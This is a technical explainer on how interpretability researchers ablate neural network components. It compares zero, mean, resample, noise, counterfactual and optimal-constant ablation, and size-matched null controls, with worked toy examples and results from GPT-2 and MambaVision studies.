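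Mean ablation and resampling can give very different results, although some researchers use mean ablation as an approximation to resampling that takes less compute. Suppose a model classifies athletes by which of three sports they play, and a researcher ablates the part that identifies the athlete. If replacing its output with the average reduces the model to chance, accuracy will be one third. If the replacement always comes from an athlete in a different sport, the model may output that sport every time, which would make accuracy zero.

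With resampled values, it is better to average the network's predictions over many replacements and then compute the loss once. In the two-answer network, the replacements 4 and 6 give "yes" probabilities of 0.047 and 0.953, which average to 0.5. The gap is then 0.50 nats, compared with 1.36 when the losses are averaged. If the network has a third answer that switches on near 5, the gap is still 0.50, compared with 0.76 for the best constant. Averaging the predictions first can never give a larger KL gap than averaging the losses. But it requires many runs for each input, and the network may be unable to produce the averaged prediction in any single run. Conflicting clues can also still distort the individual predictions being averaged.

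### Noise

A researcher can add random noise to a component's output to see how sensitive the network is to disturbances there. The noisy value still depends on the input, so this doesn't fully remove the component's information. A little noise leaves nearly all of it, while a lot of noise removes more but may push the value far outside its normal range. The score therefore depends on the noise level, and no level cleanly separates the effect of lost information (deletion) from the effect of a misleading value (spoofing).

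Noise is more common at the network's input, as part of activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run into another. The researcher adds noise to the key words, which spoils the answer, and then restores one component's normal value to see how much of the answer returns. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda) used noise three times the standard deviation of the word representations, and compared this method with replacing the key words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

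In GPT-2 XL, noise made factual recall appear concentrated in MLP blocks around layer 16. The measured effect there was two to five times higher than with word swaps, which showed no clear peak in those layers. The methods also disagreed about indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. When importance was measured by the probability of the right name, word swaps identified one of the three main heads that copy the name to the output, while noise identified none. Noise found one of two heads that detect repeated names, and word swaps missed both.

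One of these results looks like an error caused by the noise. A first-layer head that normally helps detect the repeated name appeared to harm performance. Zhang and Nanda found that the head had largely stopped attending to the earlier copy of the name. It reads the word representations directly, so it receives the noise at full strength. They call this evidence tentative and don't claim that noise generally inflates results. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, word swaps gave sharper peaks than noise. Zhang and Nanda still recommend word swaps because the model could plausibly receive the altered prompts.

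### Counterfactual ablation

Counterfactual ablation takes the replacement value from a prompt that matches the original except for the detail under study. The two prompts usually share all but a few tokens, so most of the information in the replacement value is consistent with the untouched components. Resampling from random prompts doesn't ensure this consistency. When Li and Janson ablated many connections at once, resampling did relatively little damage on a task about years, where all prompts follow one template. It did relatively more damage on IOI, which has several templates, so two random prompts may differ at almost every token. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

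The choice of partner prompt determines what the ablation removes. In Li and Janson's example, Alice and Bob become Charlie and David, and the first name is repeated in both prompts. A component that marks the position of the repeated name would have nearly the same output on both, so its score would be close to zero even if the network relied on it. Wang and colleagues replaced the three mentions with three different names, which also removes the repetition. They then averaged the component's output over many such prompts, a counterfactual version of mean ablation.

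Guo and colleagues use this dependence to infer what information each component supplies. A factual prompt has a subject, such as a person, and a relation, such as "is a citizen of". When the two prompts differed in both, swapping the first MLP block's output gave a score of 0.214. The score fell only to 0.172 when the prompts shared a subject, but to 0.081 when they shared a relation. For the attention heads in the tenth layer, the score fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the prompts shared a subject, and a shared relation made little difference. The MLP block seems to supply mainly the relation and the attention heads mainly the subject, which a single score from replacement with zero or the mean couldn't show.

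A partner prompt with a different correct answer can also introduce misinformation about the detail under study, as Han and colleagues' swapped arithmetic problems did. A partner prompt with no correct answer is safer for measuring lost information, but may be harder to construct.

Many behaviours have no convenient partner prompt. "Paris is not a city in the country of" has one more token than the version without "not", so the later tokens don't line up with their counterparts. Reversing the order of two directions or misspelling a word causes similar problems. Li and Janson add that researchers will want to study broad abilities, such as grammar, on ordinary text, where they can't build each pair by hand. A low score may also mean only that the partner prompt supplied the information the network needed.

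### How the replacement defines the task

The choice of replacement can also change which task a score measures. Every IOI prompt calls for a name, and a component's average output over IOI prompts may carry that information. If so, mean ablation over these prompts preserves it, and the score measures only the component's effect on the choice between the two names. Zero ablation removes the information, so the score also includes the component's effect on predicting a name at all. Replacing the output with an average over general web text would remove most of the information too. A description of mean ablation is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inputs used for the average.

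On this view, a component's importance for IOI has no single correct value, and the researcher has to choose the replacement that fits the question. Zero is suited to finding everything the network needs to produce the behaviour from scratch, while a researcher who takes the setting as given and wants to know how the network solves the task within it can use a mean over task prompts.

This conflicts with Li and Janson's account. A fact shared by every IOI prompt gives no information about which prompt the network is reading, so they would count the extra damage from zero ablation as spoofing. But conveying that a name is needed may be part of what the component does, and a set of prompts that all need names can't reveal this. Optimal ablation doesn't avoid the problem, because a constant tuned on IOI prompts can also supply whatever those prompts have in common. Adding prompts that call for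 other kinds of word would settle the matter, because the need for a name would then vary between inputs and every total ablation would remove that information.

The choice of task can't explain a difference between mean and resample ablation over the same prompts, though, since both remove the same information.

### Repeating a result with another replacement

Some recent studies check their conclusions by repeating the measurements with a different replacement value. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani ablated circuits for six tasks in five language models. They used zero in the main experiments, then repeated them with per-position averages over altered versions of the prompts. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, the drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.97. With both methods, they concluded that ablating one task's circuit harms other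 tasks about as much as its own.

Scores for circuits made of single neurons were less stable, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.80 for the two ways of selecting neurons. In both Llama models, the circuits from one selection method looked less necessary with averages than with zero, as their scores fell from 0.48 and 0.49 to 0.39 and 0.36. The score is the extra accuracy lost when the circuit is ablated instead of random neurons, as a fraction of the model's original accuracy. The main conclusion, that neuron circuits are specific to their tasks, held under both methods and was somewhat stronger with averages. These conclusions rest on comparisons between ablations with the same kind of replacement, so some of the damage from the replacement value may cancel out, which doesn't happen when a single component is scored on its own.

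Guo and colleagues also repeated their factual-recall test with means in place of zeros. Values from matched prompts still did more damage than the mean in both components they focused on, but the difference shrank from 0.092 to 0.067 in the MLP block and from 0.029 to 0.011 in the attention heads. They expected the difference to shrink because they regard the mean as gentler than zero. But a smaller difference means that the mean did more damage than zero, about 0.103 compared with 0.078 in the MLP block and 0.027 compared with 0.009 in the attention heads.

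## Finding the constant that does least harm

Zero, the mean and a resampled value are all guesses at a harmless replacement. Optimal ablation searches for one instead. Li and Janson define the replacement value as the constant a* that keeps the ablated network's output as close as possible, on average, to its normal output:

a* = the value of a that minimizes g(a), where g(a) = E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))]

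Here X is a random input from the task, M(X) is the network's normal output, and M_A(X, a) is its output when component A's output is set to a. L measures the distance between the two outputs and is usually the KL divergence. g(a) is the ablation loss gap for the constant a, and the optimal gap is g(a*).

### The search

No formula gives a* for a real network, but gradient descent can find a good approximation. The procedure is:

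1. Draw two separate samples of inputs from the task, one for fitting the constant and one for measuring the gap.
2. Start with a equal to the component's average output on the fitting sample.
3. Run the intact and ablated networks on a small batch of inputs, compute the average KL divergence, and move a a small step in the direction that lowers it. Leave the network's weights alone.
4. Repeat with new batches until the divergence stops falling.
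5. Measure the gap for the final constant on the other sample, along with the gaps for any other replacement values, so that all the methods face the same inputs.

On IOI, Li and Janson fit a separate constant for each token position and leave the opening padding token alone, as they do for mean ablation. For attention heads, they search over the 64 numbers that a head in GPT-2 small computes per token. A fixed matrix turns these into the 768 numbers that the head adds to the residual stream. If they searched over all lists of 768 numbers, the constant could have components in directions the head can never write in.

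The separate measuring sample matters because the search adjusts 9,216 numbers for an MLP block and 12 token positions, enough to fit chance patterns in a small sample and make the gap look too low. On fresh inputs, the expected gap can't be lower than the optimal gap, since no constant does better than a* on average. Stopping the search early or settling in a local minimum also raises the gap. A gap measured on fresh inputs therefore tends to overstate the optimal gap and understate the excess gap.

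In the three-answer network from earlier, stopping the search early can cause a large error. The gap is 9.81 nats when the constant a is set to the mean, 5, but only 0.76 nats at the best constants, 4.5 and 5.5. Gradient descent from 5 moves a upwards, but the gap falls slowly until a reaches 5.5 and the answer "other" switches off. A researcher who stopped at 5.3 would report 9.36 nats, about twelve times the true minimum. One check is to repeat the search from other starting points, such as zero or a value the component produced on a real input.

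### Why no total ablation has a smaller gap

Let Z be the replacement value in any total ablation. Z may be random, but it is independent of the input X. Suppose Z happens to equal a. Because of the independence, this tells us nothing about X, so the expected loss in this case is g(a). Averaging over all the values Z can take gives

gap = E[g(Z)] ≥ g(a*)

The inequality holds because g(a) is at least g(a*) for every a. Zero and mean ablation are special cases in which Z is constant. In the two-answer network, g is 1.36 nats at both 4 and 6 and 0.50 at 5. Resampling averages g(4) and g(6), which gives 1.36 nats, so it does worse than setting the value to 5.

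The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation or added noise, because their replacement values depend on the input and could in principle do less damage than any constant. It also doesn't cover averaging the network's predictions over many replacements before computing the loss. In the three-answer network, this averaging gave a gap of 0.50 nats, compared with 0.76 for the best constant. The result holds only for the loss and inputs that define g, so a constant fitted to minimize KL divergence on IOI prompts may be a poor choice for another measure or task.

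### When the best constant is the mean

The previous section gave the condition: the network's output is M·a + b, with M independent of A(X), and the loss is squared error. To see why the mean is then the best constant, let μ be the mean of A(X) and split the expected loss into two parts:

E‖M(A(X) − a)‖² = E‖M(A(X) − μ)‖² + E‖M(μ − a)‖²

The cross term is zero because A(X) − μ averages to zero and M is independent of A(X). The first part doesn't depend on a, and the second is zero when a = μ.

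With KL divergence, the mean may not be the best constant even if the network's raw scores are linear in a. Suppose component A in the two-answer network outputs 6 on 90% of inputs and 4 on the rest. Its mean is 5.8, but the best constant is about 5.61. At that constant, the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.862, which is its average "yes" probability in normal operation. The gap is 0.210 nats at the best constant and 0.227 at the mean. The difference between these gaps can be much larger if later layers respond unusually to values between the ones they normally receive, as they do in the three-answer network.

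### Results for single components

Li and Janson compared six methods on IOI, using all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small. Counterfactual mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over prompts with altered names.

| Ablation | Average gap (nats) | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
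| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about two thirds of the mean-ablation gap and almost nine tenths of the zero-ablation gap are excess. This is strong evidence that the replacement value can account for most of an ablation score.

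The rank correlations are weaker evidence. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the reference because its matched prompts limit conflicting clues, and optimal ablation agrees with it best. But counterfactual ablation isn't a ground truth, and its average gap suggests that it also causes a good deal of spoofing. A rank correlation also weights the order of components that barely matter as heavily as the order of those that matter most.

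Counterfactual and optimal ablation give similar gaps for a typical component, with a median ratio of 88.9%, but the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal gap. Both figures can be right because the median ratio counts every component equally, while an average gap depends mostly on the components with large gaps.

The published figures imply that the gaps are uneven across components. Over the 156 components, the counterfactual gaps add up to about 4.6 nats and the optimal gaps to about 0.55. In half of the components, the optimal gap is at least 88.9% of the counterfactual gap, so the counterfactual gaps in that half add up to at most 0.55/0.889, or about 0.6 nats. The counterfactual gaps in the other half therefore add up to at least about 4.0 nats, and the optimal gaps there add up to at most about 14% of that total.

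This is probably because a component that carries little information about the names also brings in little misinformation from the partner prompt. But a head that copies a name to the output will copy the partner prompt's name instead, and the network may then favour a name that isn't in the sentence. If so, counterfactual ablation is least reliable for the components researchers most want to measure, and the median ratio doesn't show this.

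GPT-2 may also be an unusual model for comparing replacement values. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) measured how much accuracy language models lost on grammatical tests when selected units were set to zero or to a mean. The two sets of losses correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations are close to zero. The correlation was only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages are often far from zero. The large penalty for zero ablation in GPT-2 small may therefore not carry over to newer models. These tests didn't include optimal constants, so they don't show how far the mean is from the best constant in those models.

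### Causal tracing with a constant instead of noise

Researchers use causal tracing, the noise-based form of activation patching from the previous section, to find where a model recalls a fact. A component's score is the share of the right answer's lost probability that returns when the researcher restores that component. Li and Janson overwrote the words that name the subject with a fitted constant instead of adding noise to them. In their conference talk, they compare this to replacing "France" with a generic country.

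Li and Janson tested both methods on GPT-2 XL, fitting the constants on 60% of the prompts and comparing the methods on the other 40%. The model normally gave the right answer a probability of 30.6%. Noise lowered this to 12.3% and the constant lowered it to 8.7%. The constant did more damage, but this doesn't contradict the proof, because noise leaves some information about the subject in place. Li and Janson also chose the constant to minimize the loss after restoring the component, not before.

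The constant distinguished the important layers more clearly than noise did. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the peak with noise was 20.2%. For groups of five layers centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Restoring layer 30, 32 or 34 alone recovered more than 8% with the constant.

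The choice also affects an earlier claim that the subject's last token is a uniquely important site for the MLP blocks in layers 10 to 20 during factual recall. With noise, restoring MLP outputs at that token alone recovered 19.3%, more than half of the 33.8% recovered by restoring them at every subject token. With the constant, the figures were 11.1% and 35.2%, so the last token accounted for less than a third.

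The higher peak may partly reflect the fitting procedure. Li and Janson fit a new constant for each component they restore, and choose it to make the restored network perform as well as possible, which tends to raise the measured effect. The procedure can't easily explain why the middle layers' effect fell. But a sharper result isn't necessarily more accurate, and there is no independent record of where GPT-2 XL stores these facts to check it against. Li and Janson say it remains to be seen whether locating facts this way helps with tasks such as editing them.

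### Is the excess gap entirely spoofing?

Li and Janson attribute the excess gap "entirely" to spoofing. Missing information can't explain it, but spoofing may not explain all of it. The best constant may also have a low gap because it actively helps the network, which would account for some of the excess.

A constant can help by switching on a mechanism that the intact network doesn't use. In the previous section's network with a backup, a constant of 5 makes the network use component B in place of A. The optimal gap is therefore zero, and the whole resampling gap of 1.36 nats is excess. Without the backup, the excess gap from resampling was 0.86 nats. The resampled values cause the same amount of spoofing in both networks, so the extra 0.50 nats must come from the backup's ability to replace A. When a constant switches on a backup like this, the excess gap is no longer a minimum estimate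 of spoofing.

Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may activate unused mechanisms. They think a model is unlikely to have many such "dormant" mechanisms for a complex task, because the redundancy would waste computation. IOI is hard to reconcile with this view, because Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that copy the name when the usual heads are ablated.

They also tested whether fitted constants could create the behaviour from unrelated parts of the model. They kept random sets of connections, replaced everything else with fitted constants, and got an average loss of 2.72 nats on IOI, compared with 0.18 for connections chosen by a search. They used a shortened fitting procedure for both, but report that longer fitting barely reduced the loss for the random sets. The constants evidently can't produce the behaviour from just any part of the model, but this test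 doesn't rule out that they could produce it from a backup that already performs the task.

The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* gives a reason to take the objection seriously, although it concerns a search over which parts to replace with zeros. The search looked for the parts of a small language model that could complete a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. For a nonsense task, answering "is" for male names and "when" for female ones, the search still found about 30 units that did this with a loss below 0.05, compared with about 10 for the real task. Some units also played different roles in the reduced model than in the original. An optimal constant has much less freedom, since only one component changes and the target is the model's own output. But in both cases, a low loss after optimization doesn't show that the model normally works that way.

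A more direct test is to change something earlier in the network and see whether the ablated and intact networks respond alike. Li and Janson did this after replacing the outputs of all later attention layers at the last token with constants. They compared the ablated network with a tuned lens, which is a fitted linear map that predicts the final output from an intermediate layer. The ablated network's response was closer to the intact network's than the tuned lens's was. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the constants did better than another approximation. The same test on a single ablated component would help detect a backup recruited by the ablation.

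### What a constant can learn from the task

A fitted constant can also supply whatever is the same on every input. If the two-answer network is tested only on inputs where A outputs 6, the best constant is 6 and the optimal gap is zero. If A outputs 6 on 90% of the inputs, the optimal gap is 0.21 nats, and with an even split it is 0.50. The network and the component are identical in all three cases. On a task with only one answer, nearly every component may look unimportant, because a constant can replace its output.

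This follows from the definition, since a component can't carry information about a difference that the task doesn't contain. But it means an optimal gap describes a component on a particular set of inputs.

It therefore helps to report how much the network's normal output varies across the inputs. One measure is the average KL divergence from the network's output on each input to its average output over all inputs. In the two-answer network, this is 0.50 nats for the even split and 0.21 for the 90% split, the same as the optimal gaps. The gap is lower for the 90% split because the inputs are less varied. If the measure is close to zero, the task can't show which components matter.

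The optimal gap can also be larger than the loss due to missing information, since Li and Janson accept that even the best constant may mislead the network, as it did in the three-answer network. An incomplete search for the best constant can make the gap too large as well. The gap can be too small if the constant activates a backup component.

A gap near zero is easier to interpret. Li and Janson treat it as support for the hypothesis that the component provides no relevant information for the task, since a fixed value works about as well as the real one. As with a mean gap of zero, this doesn't show that the network normally ignores the component.

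They extend the method to more specific hypotheses. To test whether all the relevant information lies in certain directions, a researcher can keep the component's output in those directions and replace the rest with a fitted constant. To test whether the component sorts inputs into k classes, a researcher can fit k constants and use whichever gives the lowest loss on each input. Two constants would reduce the gap to zero in the two-answer network, because A has only two values. But choosing the best constant for each input also reveals something about the right answer. In a task with two answers, two constants that each favour a different answer could produce a low loss even if the component doesn't sort inputs into two classes.

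### Later tests and the cost of the search

Later work has mostly tested optimal ablation as a tool for finding circuits, with less favourable results than Li and Janson's. For the interpretability benchmark *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used fitted constants to score individual connections and built circuits from the highest-scoring ones. On IOI in GPT-2 small, these circuits had an error of 0.30, compared with 0.29 for mean ablation and 0.03 for counterfactual ablation. On multiple-choice questions in a Qwen model, the error was 0.11 for optimal ablation, 0.21 for mean ablation and 0.07 for counterfactual ablation.

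The advantage of counterfactual ablation is unsurprising, because Mueller and colleagues also used it to evaluate the finished circuits. To save computation, they fit the constants separately from the circuit search, whereas Li and Janson fit the two together. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit, which allows a fairer comparison. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, optimal ablation scored 0.77 at identifying the circuit's connections, mean ablation 0.78 and counterfactual ablation 0.73. Optimizing the constant did not improve on using the mean here, although all three scores relied on a gradient-based approximation to the effect of each ablation.

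A low average divergence can also hide errors on uncommon inputs. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found that the hand-built IOI circuit with optimal constants gave the same answer as GPT-2 small on nearly every prompt the model got right, but on only 10.0% of those the model got wrong. With resampling instead, the circuit matched 40.6% of the wrong answers.

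None of this work repeats the 156-component comparison in a larger model. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026), on defences against malicious instructions to AI systems, cites Li and Janson's result but doesn't retest it. It also cites a similar problem in statistics, where scrambling one input variable without refitting the model gives misleading importance scores. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* lists optimal ablation among the alternatives to zero ablation, but checks its findings with mean ablation.

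Running time is probably one reason for the limited use of optimal constants. Every component needs its own search, and Mueller and colleagues found that this became impractically slow as models grew. They report results with optimal constants for GPT-2 small and a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, but not for their models with 2 and 8 billion.

A researcher can avoid many searches for the optimal constant by computing the mean-ablation gap first. The optimal gap can't be larger than the mean gap, so a component whose mean gap is negligible needs no search. Components with large mean gaps do need one, because the mean gap doesn't show how much of the damage a better constant would avoid.

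## Comparing the ablation with a scrambled change of the same size

Researchers can compare ordinary mean ablation with a second change of the same size, made at the same place in the network but with scrambled content. This check takes less work than fitting a constant for every component. If the scrambled change does as much damage, the ablation score may mainly reflect how sensitive the network is to any disturbance at that point. Kousar and Zia (2026) call this control a size-matched null in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*.

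### Building the null

A component's output is a list of numbers, one for each channel. The procedure for a component with output x is:

1. Compute the component's average output x̄ over a reference set. Kousar and Zia used 256 images.
2. Compute Δ = x̄ − x, the change that mean ablation makes.
3. Scramble Δ, either by moving its entries to different channels (the shuffled null) or by reversing the signs of about half of them at random (the sign-flip null). Use the same scrambling for every input.
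4. Add the scrambled change to x and run the network.
5. Repeat with other scramblings and average the results.

The content effect C is the damage from the real ablation minus the average damage from the null. For accuracy,

C = accuracy with the null − accuracy with the real ablation

A positive C means that the real ablation hurts more.

Suppose x is (6, 2, 1, 3) and the average is (4, 3, 1, 2). Mean ablation then changes x by Δ = (−2, 1, 0, −1). One shuffle of Δ is (0, −2, −1, 1), which has the same length, √6. Adding it to x gives later layers (6, 0, 0, 4) instead of the average.

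The two replacements also differ in how much information they remove. Mean ablation gives the same output whatever the input, so it removes all the information about the input from the component's output. The null adds a change to the component's own output, so most of that information remains. A shuffle loses only the sum of the values in each cycle of the permutation (a group of channels whose entries move round in a ring), and a random permutation of several hundred channels has only six or seven cycles on average. The sign-flip null sets about half of the channels to their averages and doubles the deviation from the average in the others. Later layers may be unable to use the remaining information in this form.

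### Results for single blocks

MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which pass information along the sequence of image patches in a running summary. Kousar and Zia tested three sizes of it (T, S and B) and two networks that use attention without Mamba, Swin-T and DeiT-Small. They ablated one block at a time on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and used ten permutations per block for the null. Damage and content effects are in percentage points of accuracy:

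| Network | Average damage per block | Average content effect | Largest effect, real ablation worse | Largest effect, null worse | Content share R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | −0.016 | 0.190 | 0.163 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | −0.010 | 0.245 | 0.325 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | +0.037 | 0.135 | 0.011 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | +0.071 | 1.007 | 1.250 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | −0.108 | 4.222 | 8.749 | 0.91 |

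In MambaVision-T, the 90% interval for the average content effect runs from −0.044 to +0.016 points. Kousar and Zia chose 0.10 points as the margin for a negligible effect after a pilot but before the full runs, and all three MambaVision models fall within it. The blocks of MambaVision-T also rank in much the same order under the scrambled change as under ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The block that does the most damage when ablated would be considered the most important in the network under a standard analysis, but it also ranks first under the scrambled change. The model loses 1.13 points when this block is ablated and 1.29 points when the scrambled change is applied instead.

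The other two networks show that the test can detect content. The real ablation does up to 4.2 points more damage than the scrambled change in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T.

But an average content effect near zero is weak evidence on its own, because large effects in opposite directions can cancel. This happens in DeiT-Small, where the average is only −0.108. The results for individual blocks are more informative. After correction for multiple tests, at most two blocks in each MambaVision model have a significant content effect, compared with eight of twelve in Swin-T and seven of twelve in DeiT-Small.

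Ten permutations are also much safer than one. The content effect of the first block of Swin-T was 1.65 points with one permutation and 0.32 points with ten.

### Content effects relative to damage

A block that costs 0.1 points of accuracy can't do 1 point more damage than its null, so part of the near-match in MambaVision is simply due to how little damage its blocks do. To allow for this, Kousar and Zia compute a content share for each network:

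R = √( Σ max(C² − v, 0) / Σ d² )

The sums run over blocks, d is the damage from the real ablation, and v is the sampling variance of C. Subtracting v corrects for noise, which inflates C². R is 0 if the nulls reproduce the damage for every block and 1 if the content effects are as large as the damage.

By this measure, MambaVision-T is close to Swin-T, and MambaVision-S is higher than both. The estimate for MambaVision-B is too noisy to distinguish from zero. The claim that ablating a MambaVision block measures its position and not its content therefore holds only in absolute terms. MambaVision stands out mainly because losing any one block does it little harm.

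DeiT-Small's R of 0.91 does not by itself show that content matters far more in that network, because R squares the content effects and so rises whether the real ablation or the null does more damage. In DeiT-Small's first block, the null does 10.1 points of damage and the real ablation 1.4. This block supplies about three quarters of the sum in the numerator, and without it the published per-layer figures give an R of about 0.46. Leaving out the first block of Swin-T raises R from 0.24 to about 0.43, because that block accounts for most of the squared damage but has a small content effect. Without these first blocks, both networks are close to MambaVision-S, which has an R of 0.42.

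### Whether the null is itself off-distribution

The first layer of DeiT-Small also shows that a null can do more damage than the ablation it is meant to match. Shuffling can move large changes into channels that normally hold small values. If this happened in MambaVision too, the extra damage from the null could cancel a real content effect and leave C near zero.

The sign-flip null keeps the size of the change in every channel. In MambaVision-T, it gave an average content effect of −0.005 points, and the damage it caused had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the damage caused by the shuffled null. Kousar and Zia conclude that shuffling didn't produce the near-match. The result is reassuring but not decisive, because the sign-flip null is identical to the real ablation in about half of the channels. In the others, it doubles deviations from the average, which may also be unusual.

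A poorly chosen null has misled researchers before. Earlier work on GPT-2 small found that replacing internal values with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction changed the predictions much more than a random change of the same length, and called these reconstruction errors pathological. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated the comparison with more realistic changes: the difference between two real activations from other inputs, or between two random activations with the same averages and correlations as real ones. These changed the predictions about as much as the reconstruction errors did, although the match varied by layer.

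The same idea would give a more demanding null for ablation. A researcher could take the component's outputs on two other inputs, subtract one from the other, scale the difference to the length of Δ and add it. This would preserve the usual sizes and correlations of the channels.

Lee and Heimersheim also found that, at equal length, changes that subtract the original activation do more damage than changes that don't, which made the comparison unfair for their purpose. In an ablation, subtracting the original output deletes the information, so a null should leave out that subtraction.

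Kousar and Zia also tried resample ablation on MambaVision-T. On average it did 0.18 points more damage than mean ablation, and it did significantly more damage in seven of the twelve blocks and significantly less in none. Resampling should have done less damage if mean ablation worked mainly by writing unnatural values. The two methods ranked the blocks almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96.

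They attribute the extra damage to size, since resampling makes a change about √2 times as large as mean ablation does. But a resampled output also carries another image's content, so spoofing could also explain the extra damage. The result counts against unnatural values as the main cause, but it can't separate the effect of size from that of spoofing.

The reference set for the mean can also hide a content effect. When Kousar and Zia enlarged the images to 384 pixels, the average content effect was 0.23 points with means computed at the new size and −0.005 with the old means. The old means add the same kind of mismatch to the real ablation and the null, making them harder to tell apart.

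### Confidence and class ranking

The near-match holds for accuracy but not for the probability of the correct class. In MambaVision-T, ablating any of the first four Mamba blocks lowered the log-probability by 0.009 to 0.045 nats more than the nulls did. For the last two attention blocks, the nulls lowered it by 0.04 to 0.10 nats more than ablation did. These differences are small, but nearly all are statistically significant.

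Kousar and Zia then measured the correct class's rank among the 1,000 classes, which doesn't depend on the network's overall confidence. They used log(1 + rank), with rank 0 for a correct answer. Ablating a block raised this value by 0.006 on average, and the average content effect was −0.0001 with the shuffled null and +0.0005 with the sign-flip null. The part of the damage that depends on the block's content is therefore mostly a shift in confidence.

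MambaVision may be especially prone to such shifts, because its training leaves it underconfident. MambaVision-T is right on 82% of images, but its average confidence is 61%. KL divergence is sensitive to changes in confidence as well as ranking, so a match in accuracy doesn't imply a match in the KL gaps that Li and Janson use.

### What a match proves

A match shows that the size and place of a change are enough to predict its damage, but it doesn't show that the damage is spoofing. Suppose a linear network copies a component's 100 channels straight to its output, and the measure of damage is squared error. The error is the squared length of the change, so the real ablation and every null do the same damage, and C is zero. But the mean is the best constant in a linear network, so the excess gap is also zero, and all the damage from the ablation comes from lost information.

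A large content effect can likewise come mostly from spoofing. In the earlier three-answer network, mean ablation replaces 4 or 6 with 5, which switches on the third answer and produces a gap of 9.81 nats. Reversing the sign of the change moves 6 to 7 and 4 to 3, which preserves all the information and produces a gap of 0.10 nats. The content effect is 9.71 nats, although the information is worth only 0.50 nats and the excess gap is 9.05 nats.

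Deletion and spoofing both depend on the direction of the change, so comparing the ablation with a change in a scrambled direction can't separate them. Comparing mean ablation with ablation to the best constant is better suited to separating them, because both ablations remove the same information.

The null can reveal fragility. In MambaVision-T, changes of about the same size relative to the residual stream reduce performance by 0.58 points at one attention block and 0.08 at one Mamba block. The network is much more sensitive at the attention block, but lost information and false information would both do more damage there. The Mamba blocks always come before the attention blocks within a stage, so the experiment can't separate the effect of block type from that of depth. A researcher who finds such a match shouldn't use the ablation scores to rank what the blocks compute, and would need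 to fit the best constant to learn how much of the damage was avoidable.

### Removing groups of blocks

Content matters far more when a whole group of blocks is ablated at once. Kousar and Zia ablated all the Mamba blocks of each MambaVision model together, and then all the attention blocks.

The null needs extra care here. The changes at different blocks may point in similar directions and add up in the residual stream, and giving each block its own permutation would destroy this alignment. Kousar and Zia therefore also ran a version with one shared permutation for all the blocks in a stage. The damage in percentage points was:

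| Network | Blocks removed | Sum of single-block damage | Damage from removing all together | Aligned null | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | Mamba | 1.06 | 3.90 | 1.80 | 2.10 |
| MambaVision-T | Attention | 2.96 | 20.58 | 7.81 | 12.77 |
| MambaVision-S | Mamba | 0.78 | 3.14 | 1.54 | 1.60 |
| MambaVision-S | Attention | 1.79 | 9.32 | 3.82 | 5.50 |
| MambaVision-B | Mamba | 0.51 | 2.42 | 0.40 | 2.02 |
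| MambaVision-B | Attention | 1.08 | 9.10 | 1.10 | 8.00 |

Removing a group does 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of its single-block effects. For the aligned nulls, the ratio is only 1.4 to 2.5. Alignment matters, since the null for the attention blocks of MambaVision-T would do only 4.22 points of damage with separate permutations. For pairs of blocks, alignment explains most of the extra damage. Of the four pairs that interacted most strongly, only one did significantly more damage when removed than its aligned null did.

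The network can evidently lose almost any single block and still work, but not all the blocks of one type. A content effect near zero for one block is therefore no evidence that the block computes nothing useful, since other blocks may compensate for its loss. The group results still don't separate deletion from spoofing, because writing six averages at once may also create a combination that never occurred in training.

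### Comparing a head with other heads

Another control applies the same type of ablation to a different component. Huang (2026) used it on GPT-2 small in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, after finding that an existing program didn't ablate single heads.

Each attention layer in GPT-2 small places the outputs of its 12 heads side by side, 64 numbers per head, and multiplies the resulting 768 numbers by a matrix that mixes them. The program used a hook, code that intercepts values while the network runs, to set 64 numbers to zero after this multiplication, when every number can contain contributions from all 12 heads. It therefore removed part of the whole layer's output and left most of the intended head's contribution in place. The correct hook sets the head's own 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication.

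Huang compared the two hooks on a copying task in which the model reads four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and has to supply the fourth. The two hooks' scores for the 144 heads had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. Changing the replacement value cannot correct an error like this.

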